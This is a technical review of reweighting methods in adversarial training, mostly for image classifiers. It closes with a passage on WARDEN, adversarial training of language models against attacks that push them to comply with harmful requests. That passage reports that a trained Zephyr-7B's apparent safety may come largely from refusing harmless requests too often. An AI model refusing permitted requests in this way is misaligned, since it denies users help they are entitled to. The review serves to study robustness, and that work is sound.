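At the best checkpoint, MART beats standard training by 5.9 points against PGD-20 and 3.9 against the CW attack, but loses 3.1 points in clean accuracy. It beats TRADES by 2.2 and 2.6 points against the same attacks, respectively. MART also overfits less, losing almost nothing against CW between its best and last checkpoints. To check for misleading gradients, the researchers ran SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. It did no better than PGD. The paper predates AutoAttack, a harder test.

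MART still helped when the training data included 500,000 extra unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labelled. Its accuracy against a 20-step attack was 65.04%, compared with 63.10% for a method that used the TRADES loss on the same data. Its clean accuracy was 86.30%, 3.4 points lower than that method's.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) applies a similar idea to TRADES, strengthening its penalty for images that are more vulnerable to attack. The paper derives the new penalty from an upper bound on the boundary risk, which is the chance that an attack can change the network's prediction. It reports better results than existing methods.

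### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

A low probability for the true class can mean that the network is undecided or that it is confidently wrong. Entropy distinguishes the two:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Kim, Tack and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, make each perturbed image's weight proportional to the entropy of the network's output on it:

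$$w_i \;\propto\; H\big(p(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

The next table compares this weighting with focal weighting for four possible model outputs on adversarial examples. The last two columns show each weight multiplied by 1 − p_y, the magnitude of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the true-class logit.

| Probabilities, true class first | Focal weight, γ = 1 | Entropy | Focal pull | Entropy-weighted pull |
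|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

Focal weighting gives the last image the most influence, while entropy weighting gives it the smallest weight of the four. The small weight limits the damage if the image is mislabeled, but it also means the model learns less from the image if the label is correct.

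Kim and colleagues are concerned with the second image, which the network still classifies correctly, though a small change could flip the label. They found that earlier weighted methods, which did well against untargeted PGD, made the internal representations of perturbed images from different classes overlap. This left more images with high-entropy predictions and made the networks more vulnerable to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class.

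This fits the weakness of cross-entropy that Robey and colleagues described. When the predicted probabilities are nearly even, a wrong class needs only a small increase to overtake the correct one, so a targeted attack can change the label where untargeted PGD only raises the loss.

Giving high-entropy images more weight during training should make the model's predictions on them more decisive. Kim and colleagues report a large increase in robust accuracy on several datasets. The comparison under AutoAttack is best discussed with the other tests of weighted models.

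The trainer should treat the entropy as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the network can reduce its weighted loss by becoming more certain of a wrong answer, since that lowers the entropy. With two classes, the update makes the mistake worse in this way whenever the true class's probability under attack is below about 0.18.

### Sharing weight within each image

Weights calculated from one attack may not work well against another. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. GAIRAT beat standard training against PGD, the attack used in training, but did worse against CW.

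The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW. An image that PGD barely affects can therefore get almost no weight even though it is vulnerable to CW.

This mismatch cannot fully explain GAIRAT's weakness against CW, which remained when the researchers trained with CW perturbations. They concluded that counting steps works only for PGD. Alternatively, giving most of the training set so little weight may do harm whichever attack is used to set the weights.

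Their alternative, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), divides the weight between an image and its own perturbed versions. With m attacks, the loss for image i is

$$\Big[C - \sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\Big]_+ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\,L(\theta, \tilde{x}_{ij}, y_i)$$

Here x̃ᵢⱼ is the version that attack j produces, ωᵢⱼ is its weight, and the bracket with a plus sign becomes zero if its content is negative. C is the smallest total weight that an image can have. The weight comes from a measure V of how safe the perturbed version is:

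$$\omega = \alpha\,(1-V)^{\beta}$$

For PGD, V is the true class's probability, so the weight has the same form as focal weighting. For CW, V is the true class's probability minus the highest probability among the other classes, which is the same margin that MAIL uses.

Suppose there is one PGD attack and α, β and C are all 1. If the true class has a probability of 0.9 under attack, the perturbed image gets a weight of 0.1 and the clean image gets 0.9. If the probability is 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The two weights sum to 1 in both cases, so no image drops out of training. When several attacks succeed, the total can exceed C, and the method then weights some images more than others.

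Equal total weights do not give images equal influence, either. Suppose the easy image has a true-class probability of 0.95 before the attack and the hard one 0.6. Under LRAT, the weighted pulls of the clean and perturbed versions add up to 0.055 for the easy image and 0.72 for the hard one, a ratio of 13. Standard adversarial training gives 0.1 and 0.8, a ratio of 8. LRAT still favours hard images, but far less than GAIRAT does.

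Gao and colleagues report these accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| LRAT | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

LRAT avoids GAIRAT's collapse, but its advantage over standard training shrinks from 1.9 points against PGD to 0.8 against CW and 0.03 against AutoAttack, the last of which is well within the variation between runs. Keeping every image in training seems to prevent the collapse without adding robustness that holds up against stronger attacks.

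### A focal-weighted loss from an AI agent

In 2026 an AI agent proposed combining focal weighting with TRADES. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) gave AI models 140 tasks that each called for a new machine-learning method. One task was to design an adversarial training procedure. The agents could change the training attack and the loss, but not the networks, the learning-rate schedule or the test attacks. They saw working code for PGD training, TRADES, MART and other methods, and could run up to three tests before submitting.

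The model Qwen 3.6 Plus submitted "Robust Focal TRADES". It uses the same kind of attack as TRADES and then minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + w\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + 6w\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad w = 1 - p_y(x+\delta)$$

According to the agent's notes, this method generalises MART and takes its weight from the perturbed image instead of the clean one. Unlike MART, it weights the adversarial cross-entropy as well as the divergence.

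Among the submissions from five AI models, this one did worst on MNIST and best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experts who reviewed the code for Lyu and colleagues concluded that focal weighting helps on "harder, multi-class problems" but destabilises training on MNIST. The number of classes cannot explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, since both have ten.

A more likely reason is that the weights are not normalised. Adversarially trained networks classify most perturbed MNIST digits correctly, so w soon becomes small. If the true class has a probability of 0.95 under attack, w is 0.05, and the coefficient of the divergence falls from 6 to 0.3. The clean loss keeps its full weight and dominates training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many perturbed images stay difficult, so w stays larger. Dividing w by its batch average would test this explanation.

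The ranking is weak evidence for focal weighting itself, because the five submissions differed in many ways and the reviewers did not compare this one with an equally weighted version. First place among the agents also does not mean that the loss beat existing methods. Across the benchmark's eight tasks on trustworthy learning, including this one, Qwen's final submissions averaged 31.2 points, while the best human-designed methods averaged 45.6.

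GPT-5.4 also used confidence to set its weights, but put a floor under them:

$$w = 0.35 + 0.65\,\max\big(1-p_y(x),\; \sigma(-m)\big)$$

Here m is the logit margin on the clean image and σ is the sigmoid function. The weights range from 0.35 to 1, so every image keeps some influence, as in LRAT, and the hardest image counts at most about three times as much as the easiest. The reviewers called this the most distinctive of the five methods and noted that no other model had explicitly used the logit margin.

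## Weights chosen by optimisation

GAIRAT, MAIL and focal weighting use formulas whose slopes and cut-offs their designers set by hand. Other methods find the weights by solving a second optimisation problem. Some search for the weights that maximise the current network's loss, and others search for the weights that most improve robustness on held-out images.

### The worst case over weights

Suppose PGD has perturbed n images and the network's losses on them are ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ. An adversary who could divide a total weight of 1 among the images would put all of it on the one with the highest loss. Training on one image at a time would be unstable, so the adversary pays a penalty for moving away from equal weights:

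$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i \ell_i \;-\; \tau \sum_i w_i \log(n w_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights, and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. To solve the problem, add a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each wᵢ to zero:

$$\ell_i - \tau\big(\log(n w_i) + 1\big) - \mu = 0$$

Only ℓᵢ and wᵢ differ between images, so log wᵢ equals ℓᵢ/τ plus a constant. Since the weights add up to 1,

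$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

The objective is strictly concave in the weights, so there is no other maximum. The result is softmax applied to losses instead of logits. Putting these weights back into the objective gives

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)$$

For losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0, the weights and the objective are:

| τ | Weight, loss 0.2 | Weight, loss 1.0 | Weight, loss 2.0 | Objective |
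|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.305 | 0.330 | 0.365 | 1.094 |
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.240 | 0.652 | 1.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000002 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1.890 |

As τ grows, the weights approach one third each and the objective approaches the mean loss, 1.067. As τ shrinks towards zero, the weight on the hardest image approaches one and the objective approaches that image's loss, 2.0.

These weights depend on the perturbations, but the attack can still maximise each image's plain loss. The objective rises whenever any image's loss rises, so the same perturbations also maximise the objective. With GAIRAT's weights, maximising the plain loss may not maximise the objective. With optimised weights, the gradient of the objective with respect to θ is the weighted sum of the images' gradients, so the trainer can treat the weights as constants without error.

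With cross-entropy, the factor e^(ℓ/τ) equals the true class's probability raised to the power −1/τ. At τ = 1, an image whose true class has probability 0.001 gets 100 times the weight of one whose true class has probability 0.1, and at τ = 0.1 the ratio is 10²⁰. Focal weighting gives those two images almost equal weights.

### What robustness to reweighting means

Worst-case weighting is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution among those close to the training distribution. In worst-case weighting, the adversary can only change how much each existing image counts.

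*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) distinguishes this from robustness to perturbations. It also proves that, for classification, methods of this kind can end up with the classifier that is best for the original training distribution. A short calculation shows why. Replace each loss with 1 for an error under attack and 0 for a correct answer, and let q be the error rate. The objective becomes

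$$\tau \log\big(1 + q\,(e^{1/\tau} - 1)\big)$$

The worst-case error rises with the ordinary robust error q for every τ, so the same network minimises both. Exponential weights can still change the result of training, because the trainer minimises cross-entropy instead of the number of errors and the network may not fit every image. Any gain in robust accuracy must come from these two factors.

### Doubly robust adversarial training

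*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies exponential weights to losses on perturbed images. Its method, DONE, trains the network jointly against the worst perturbation of each image and the worst weighting of the images.

The exact weights depend on the losses of the whole training set, which would take too long to compute at every update. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) describes a simple substitute, which is to apply softmax to the losses in the current batch. But this biases the gradient, because the logarithm of a batch average is not, on average, the logarithm of the full average. DONE reduces the bias with a running average u:

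1. Run K attack steps on each image in the batch.
2. Average e^(ℓ/τ) over the batch and blend the result into u.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch average, multiply it by τ/u, and update the parameters.

DONE changes the weights and also includes in its gradient the effect of θ on the perturbations, which standard adversarial training leaves out. To make this effect computable, Sow and colleagues replace the hard edge of the box with a penalty that grows near the edge.

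The algorithm provably approaches a point where the objective's gradient is zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained model is robust. The main version of the convergence theorem also assumes a batch size that grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the experiments used batches of 128.

They trained ResNet-18 networks for 60 epochs at a radius of 8/255. They set τ to 10 at first, cut it to 1 at epoch 40 and to 0.1 at epoch 50, so the weights were nearly equal for two thirds of training. DONE-PGD uses the usual sign steps for the attack, DONE-GD uses plain gradient steps, and DONE-ADAM uses the Adam optimiser. The CIFAR-10 results were:

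| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.10% | 49.29% | 45.22% |
| DONE-GD | 82.91% | 57.65% | 45.58% |
| DONE-PGD | 81.68% | 58.71% | 44.41% |
| DONE-ADAM | 82.25% | 58.51% | 44.20% |

DONE-GD gains 8.4 points against PGD-20 but only 0.4 against AutoAttack, where the other two versions do worse than standard training. On the three weakest classes, DONE-GD raises accuracy against PGD-20 from 28.35% to 40.13%, but Sow and colleagues give no AutoAttack figure for those classes.

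The evidence for DONE is somewhat better on other datasets. DONE-ADAM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.27% to 49.13% on SVHN and from 32.58% to 34.59% on STL-10, a small set of larger photographs. On German traffic signs, its accuracy was 57.70%, compared with 57.83% for standard training. DONE may therefore add a little real robustness on some data, though far less than its PGD results suggest.

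*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) also lets an adversary move and reweight the training examples. It reports improvements under AutoAttack of 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100, but these figures do not separate the effect of the weights from that of the different perturbations.

### An attacker who chooses the images

An attacker may prefer to target the images that are easiest to alter. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, designed a weighted loss for this situation:

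$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} e^{-\alpha m_i}\, L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Here mᵢ is the probabilistic margin on the perturbed image, as in MAIL. The researchers call the weights "learnable", but they set α by hand, and the weights change only because the network changes. They thought distributionally robust optimisation took too much computation because it needs the loss of every training image before each update.

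Their weights are much more moderate than exponential weights on the loss. Since m lies between −1 and 1, the hardest image can have at most e^(2α) times the weight of the easiest. That is about 55 times for α = 2 and 1.2 times for α = 0.1.

The algorithm also maximises the weighted loss during the attack, which can change the perturbation. In the earlier three-class example, plain PGD selected a perturbation that left the prediction correct over one that caused an error. With α = 2, their weighted losses are 1.06 and 1.37 respectively, so the attack selects the one that causes an error. A comparison with standard training therefore measures the combined effect of the new attack and the new weights.

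To simulate an attacker who prefers vulnerable images, Zeng and colleagues also weight the test images by e^(−m) when they calculate accuracy. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031:

| Method and test attack | Robust accuracy, images equal | Robust accuracy, vulnerable images favoured |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, PGD-20 on cross-entropy | 53.38% | 33.36% |
| Weighted TRADES, PGD-20 on cross-entropy | 54.10% | 36.36% |
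| TRADES, PGD-20 on a margin loss | 49.50% | 25.64% |
| Weighted TRADES, PGD-20 on a margin loss | 48.95% | 25.70% |

The three-point gain in the last column almost disappears when the test attack uses a margin loss. The weighted accuracy also depends on how confident the network is, so it can rise even when just as many attacks succeed. Suppose half the images have a margin of 0.8 under attack and the other half −0.8. Ordinary robust accuracy is 50%, and weighted accuracy is 17%. If the network becomes less confident and the margins shrink to 0.2 and −0.2, weighted accuracy rises to 40%, although no prediction has changed.

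Adding the weights to standard adversarial training raised PGD-20 accuracy only from 49.29% to 49.53%. Sow and colleagues list the same two figures in their comparison with DONE. If they took the figures from the earlier paper, whose models were trained for 100 epochs instead of 60, some of DONE's advantage against PGD-20 may come from the different training schedules.

### Learning weights from held-out images

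Worst-case weighting gives more weight to any image with a high loss, whether or not training on it helps. Bilevel learning instead looks for weights that improve the network on images outside the training set. It is called bilevel because one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The approach was first used in ordinary training. According to *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), Ren and colleagues learned a separate weight for each example in 2018, and Shu and colleagues trained a function that turns an example's loss into a weight in 2019.

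*Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Holtz, Weng and Mishne, 2022) brings this approach to adversarial training. Its method, BiLAW, uses a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network takes a margin for each class, which is the true class's probability minus that class's probability. For example, if the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the first class is correct, the margins are 0, 0.05 and 0.15. The network outputs a weight, which BiLAW then normalises within the batch.

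Each update has three steps:

1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on perturbed held-out images, and adjust the weight network to lower it.
3. Return to the original classifier and update it with the new weights.

The second step needs the effect of each weight on the held-out loss. Let gⱼ be the gradient of training image j's robust loss, and let β be the learning rate. The trial parameters are

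$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \beta \sum_j w_j\, g_j$$

and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_j} = -\beta\; g_{\text{val}}^\top g_j$$

where g_val is the gradient of the held-out robust loss at the trial parameters. The weight network's parameters then follow by ordinary backpropagation. (The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign, but the paper's explanation has the right direction.)

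An image should therefore gain weight if its gradient points the same way as the held-out gradient, not merely because it is hard. Suppose the held-out gradient is (1, 0) and two training images have gradients of (2, 1) and (−1, 3). With β = 0.1, the derivatives are −0.2 and 0.1, so the first image should gain weight and the second should lose it, even though the second has the larger gradient.

The procedure is slow because it needs attacks on both the training and the held-out images. BiLAW took 104.2 hours to train with PGD for both. Using a one-step attack for the held-out images cut this to 40.1 hours and lowered accuracy against PGD-20 only slightly, from 57.4% to 57.1%. A weight network trained on a small classifier also worked on a wide ResNet without further training, reaching 56.2%.

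### BiLAW's results

The main comparison used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. AutoAttack ran on only 1,000 test images.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| BiLAW | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 83.1% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 87.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

Unlike most weighted methods, BiLAW improves on standard training under AutoAttack as well as PGD, by 3.4 points here and by 2.4 on a smaller network. It also used a second held-out set for early stopping, which alone can raise robust accuracy. Each AutoAttack figure is based on 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points. Comparing methods on the same images is more precise, but the 1.5-point lead over TRADES is still uncertain.

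Weakening the TRADES penalty produces most of the other gains without any weights. When Holtz and colleagues lowered the penalty's coefficient from 6 to 5, ordinary TRADES reached 86.9% accuracy on clean images, 57.6% against PGD-20 and 52.0% under AutoAttack. The weighted version was 0.2 points better on clean images and 1.6 points better under AutoAttack, but slightly worse against PGD-20.

On CIFAR-100, BiLAW with TRADES raised clean accuracy from 56.5% to 62.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 26.9% to 27.2%. On MNIST, BiLAW was tested on two small networks, each with two kinds of perturbation limit. It beat standard training against PGD in all four settings but scored lower than standard training under AutoAttack in three of them.

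Part of the problem is that step 2 selects weights to lower the held-out cross-entropy on PGD's perturbations. This loss also falls if the weights make PGD less effective without making the network more robust. Learning the weights therefore does not remove the weakness that Gao and colleagues found in GAIRAT, whose weights also come from PGD. A stronger attack in step 2 would improve the criterion but make training even slower.

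### Learned weights and hand-made ones

BiLAW largely learns to favour hard images, as GAIRAT and MAIL do. Its weights correlate positively with those of both methods and are especially similar to MAIL's. Images with low weights usually show a single centred object on a plain background, while those with high weights show unusual poses, hidden objects or confusing backgrounds. DONE's weights follow the same pattern, as expected, because its formula favours high losses, whereas BiLAW could have learned to favour easy images.

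The detailed margins may not matter much. BiLAW reached 56.9% accuracy against PGD-20 when its weight network received only the loss on the perturbed image, compared with 57.4% when it received the full list of margins. The network itself seems to matter more. When Holtz and colleagues set each weight directly from the agreement between gradients, without the network, AutoAttack accuracy on the wide ResNet was 42.9%, about five points below standard training. The agreement in a single batch is probably too noisy to use alone, and the weight network smooths it over many batches.

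Wrong labels can harm both approaches, but they are more dangerous for worst-case weights, because a mislabelled image has a very high loss when the model confidently predicts its true class. *DORO* (2021) tested two distributionally robust methods in ordinary training on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records. Flipping 20% of the labels made both methods much less accurate and stable, but barely affected training with equal weights. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that a negative τ can protect against corrupted data. With τ = −1, losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 get weights of 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, so the method favours easy images.

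Bilevel learning can reduce the weight of mislabelled images if the held-out labels are correct, but *Improving Generalization via Meta Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) points out that a clean held-out set is often unavailable. BiLAW takes its held-out images from the training set, which may also contain mislabelled images. Its weight network takes only the margins as input, so a mislabelled image and a correctly labelled hard one get the same weight if their margins match. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that large weights on mislabelled images may have affected their MNIST results.

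### Exponential weights for language models

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case weights to language models, where the attacker tries to make the model comply with a harmful request. Its method, WARDEN, builds on earlier methods that perturb the numerical vectors representing a prompt. WARDEN keeps the same attack but replaces the average loss with the exponential-weight objective.

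WARDEN limits the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights, and its best-performing version recalculates the penalty strength τ for every batch. A fixed τ would weight a batch with widely spread losses much more unevenly than one with similar losses. For the three losses in the earlier example, a limit of 0.1 corresponds to τ of about 1.6, which gives the hardest example 54% of the weight instead of the 65% it gets at τ = 1.

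Zhang and colleagues tested four open models on 40 harmful requests with four kinds of attack. They added WARDEN to several training methods, and it helped CAPO most. On Mistral-7B, the average share of successful attacks fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, with little change in the model's usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, it fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model's score on harmless requests also dropped from 97.5% to 47.5%. Much of the apparent safety on Zephyr-7B may therefore come from refusing too often.

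Stronger weighting sometimes made the model more vulnerable. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded least often with a KL limit of about 0.1 and more often with higher limits. In one run with a fixed penalty strength, 53.6% of attacks succeeded, more than with equal weights. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), which applies worst-case weights to whole classes of images, also found that training often fails when the weights can move too far from equal.

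Bilevel learning may also come to need fewer computing resources. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns weights for a language model's training data without differentiating through the training procedure, and reaches a similar training loss to methods that do. The experiment measured how well the method optimises the weights, but did not test whether they make the model harder to attack.

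## Weights by class

GAIRAT, MAIL and most other methods that weight individual images aim to raise average robust accuracy. Class weights, which are the same for every image in a class, usually aim to make robustness more equal between classes, even if the average falls.

### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD and measured its accuracy on each class. These are five of the ten classes, with error rates converted to accuracies:

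| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD-20 at 8/255, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the difference. The ordinarily trained network had 0% robust accuracy on all ten classes, so clean accuracy gives a more meaningful comparison between the two training methods. The gap in clean accuracy between cars and cats was 9.5 points after ordinary training and 28.7 points after adversarial training.

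Other networks show the same pattern. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed a certified robustness score for each class on 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and cats were the weakest class in 76% of them. More robust models also tended to have a larger gap, measured as the best class's score minus the worst's, but this gap grows even if every class improves by the same proportion.

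### Why the gap widens

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two classes, one more spread out than the other. In one dimension, suppose the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.9% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one.

Suppose an attacker can move every point by up to 1. The attacker pushes each point towards the other class, so the best robust threshold is the one that would be best if the centres were at −1 and +1, which is 0.24. On clean points, this threshold lowers the easy class's error to 1.3% and raises the hard class's to 18.9%. The threshold moves towards the hard class because the easy class is more tightly packed, so under attack the move prevents more errors on easy points than it adds on hard ones.

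In real adversarial training, clean accuracy falls in every class, including the easy ones. Xu and colleagues account for this by adding features that an attacker can easily reverse.

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that a class's closeness to other classes matters more than its spread. On CIFAR-10, a class's robust accuracy correlated with its average distance from the other classes but not with its variance. In networks trained on five classes, cats had the lowest accuracy when the other four classes were animals and the highest when none of them were. The two explanations are compatible, since an attack reduces the space between classes and some classes are already close to others. A larger attack radius should then worsen the inequality between classes, and *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that it does.

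### Fair Robust Learning

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), Xu and colleagues' remedy, divides a class's robust error into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes the prediction. For cats, clean error is 34.8% and boundary error is 47.9%, so robust error is 82.7%.

FRL minimises the average robust error under two constraints for every class i:

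$$R_{\text{nat}}(i) - R_{\text{nat}} \le \tau_1, \qquad R_{\text{bndy}}(i) - R_{\text{bndy}} \le \tau_2$$

The terms without an i are averages over all classes, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the tolerances. Each constraint has a multiplier φ, which acts as an extra weight on that class's error. FRL starts from an adversarially trained network with every φ at zero, then repeats three steps:

1. Measure each class's clean and boundary errors on 300 held-out images per class.
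2. Update the multipliers by the amount of the violation, φᵢ ← φᵢ + α(R(i) − R − τ).
3. Train the network with the new weights.

With α = 0.05 and a tolerance of 5%, a class whose clean error is 19 points above average gains 0.05 × (0.19 − 0.05) = 0.007 in weight at each update. A class within the tolerance loses weight, but its multiplier cannot fall below zero. The training loss uses the divergence term from TRADES in place of boundary error.

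A second version replaces the weights on boundary error with a separate perturbation radius for each class, and a third uses both. The results on CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 5% were:

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD, average | PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, penalty of 6 | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| FRL, weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
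| FRL, radii | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Compared with standard training, class weights raised the worst class's robust accuracy by 9.4 points and lowered the average by 1.2. The combined version raised both, probably because it trained some classes at a larger radius. Compared with TRADES, its average robust accuracy was 3.4 points lower and its worst-class robust accuracy was 8.1 points higher. None of the three versions met its own tolerance on the test images. Even in the combined version, the worst class's boundary error was 8.8 points above the average.

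### When the radius has to change too

Weights reduced the worst class's boundary error only from 55.9% to 54.2%. To find out why, Xu and colleagues raised the weight on the boundary error of one class, deer, to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes. The boundary error fell, but the clean error rose, so deer gained little robustness overall.

A likely reason is that the divergence penalty ignores the label, so the network can reduce it by calling a deer a horse both before and after the attack. Training deer at up to 2.5 times the usual radius worked better, reducing their boundary error without raising their clean error. FRL therefore adjusts each class's radius with

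$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow \varepsilon_i\, e^{\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy}}(i) - \tau_2)}$$

up to a limit of 16/255.

Lee and colleagues' results appear to contradict this. Their class weights alone raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 21.3% with TRADES to 28.1%, while class radii alone raised it only to 23.6%. But they applied the weights only to the clean cross-entropy, which contains the label, and not to the divergence. Together, the two studies suggest that reweighting can help a weak class if the weight is applied to a term that rewards correct answers. In both studies, combining weights with radii worked best for the worst class.

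### Classes that are easily confused

Unlike FRL, Lee and colleagues' distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA) takes into account which classes the network confuses. It moves weight to a harder class mainly from the classes most similar to it. Let pᵢ(j) be the average probability that the network assigns to class j on images of class i. If class i is harder than class j, DAFA moves an amount proportional to pᵢ(j)pⱼ(j) from j's weight to i's.

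Suppose the network gives cat images an average probability of 0.25 of being dogs and 0.03 of being trucks, and gives the correct class 0.45 on dog images and 0.70 on truck images. The cat class gains 0.11 in weight from dogs and 0.02 from trucks, while the total weight stays the same. The idea is that moving the boundary between cats and dogs helps cats more than moving a distant boundary by the same amount.

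Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, try to separate similar classes instead of favouring one of them. They found that untargeted PGD caused over 40% of dog images to be classified as cats. The attack follows a sum of directions, one for each wrong class, and the classes most similar to the image dominate the sum.

SPAT weights the logits inside the cross-entropy. It fixes the lengths of the vectors in the final layer so that each logit is s cos θⱼ, where s is a constant and θⱼ is the angle between the image's internal representation and class j's vector. It then multiplies the logit by 1 − cos θⱼ + β for the true class and by cos θⱼ + β for each wrong class.

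Suppose a dog image has cosines of 0.8 for dog, 0.6 for cat and −0.2 for truck. With the paper's settings of s = 5 and β = 0.2, the logits are 4, 3 and −1, so the network correctly predicts dog. Multipliers of 0.4, 0.8 and 0 change the logits to 1.6, 2.4 and 0. The loss rises from 0.32 to 1.23, as if the network had predicted cat, and training keeps pushing the two classes apart. The weights are "self-paced" because they change with the angles during training.

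SPAT also adds a penalty when an attack changes which classes an image resembles. On a ResNet-18, removing the logit weights lowered accuracy against PGD-20 from 59.56% to 58.74%, while removing the penalty lowered it to 56.14%, so most of the gain came from the penalty. SPAT's lead over TRADES was 6.5 points against PGD-20 but only 0.8 against AutoAttack. Hou and colleagues aimed to raise average robustness and don't report worst-class accuracy, so it is unclear whether separating pairs of classes makes robustness more equal across classes.

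### Soft labels with class weights

A trainer can also emphasise a class by changing its labels. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the probabilities, called soft labels, that a larger "teacher" produces. Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature below 1 makes the soft labels sharper, and a temperature above 1 makes them smoother. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.67 at 1 and 0.40 at 5.

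Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, give each class its own temperature. After every epoch, their method, ABSLD, lowers the temperature for classes with above-average loss, so the student gets a stronger signal on them. They also tested it with class weights that follow the same rule:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_j |R_j - \bar R|}$$

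Rₖ is class k's cross-entropy on perturbed training images and R̄ is the average over classes. With η = 0.05, the class furthest from the average changes by 0.05 per epoch, and the weights must stay between 5/6 and 2.5. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack results were:

| Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.90% |
| FRL, weights and radii | 46.54% | 28.10% |
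| DAFA | 48.05% | 29.00% |
| Distillation without class adjustments | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.00% |
| ABSLD with class weights | 49.96% | 31.80% |
| ABSLD with class weights and radii | 49.17% | 35.00% |

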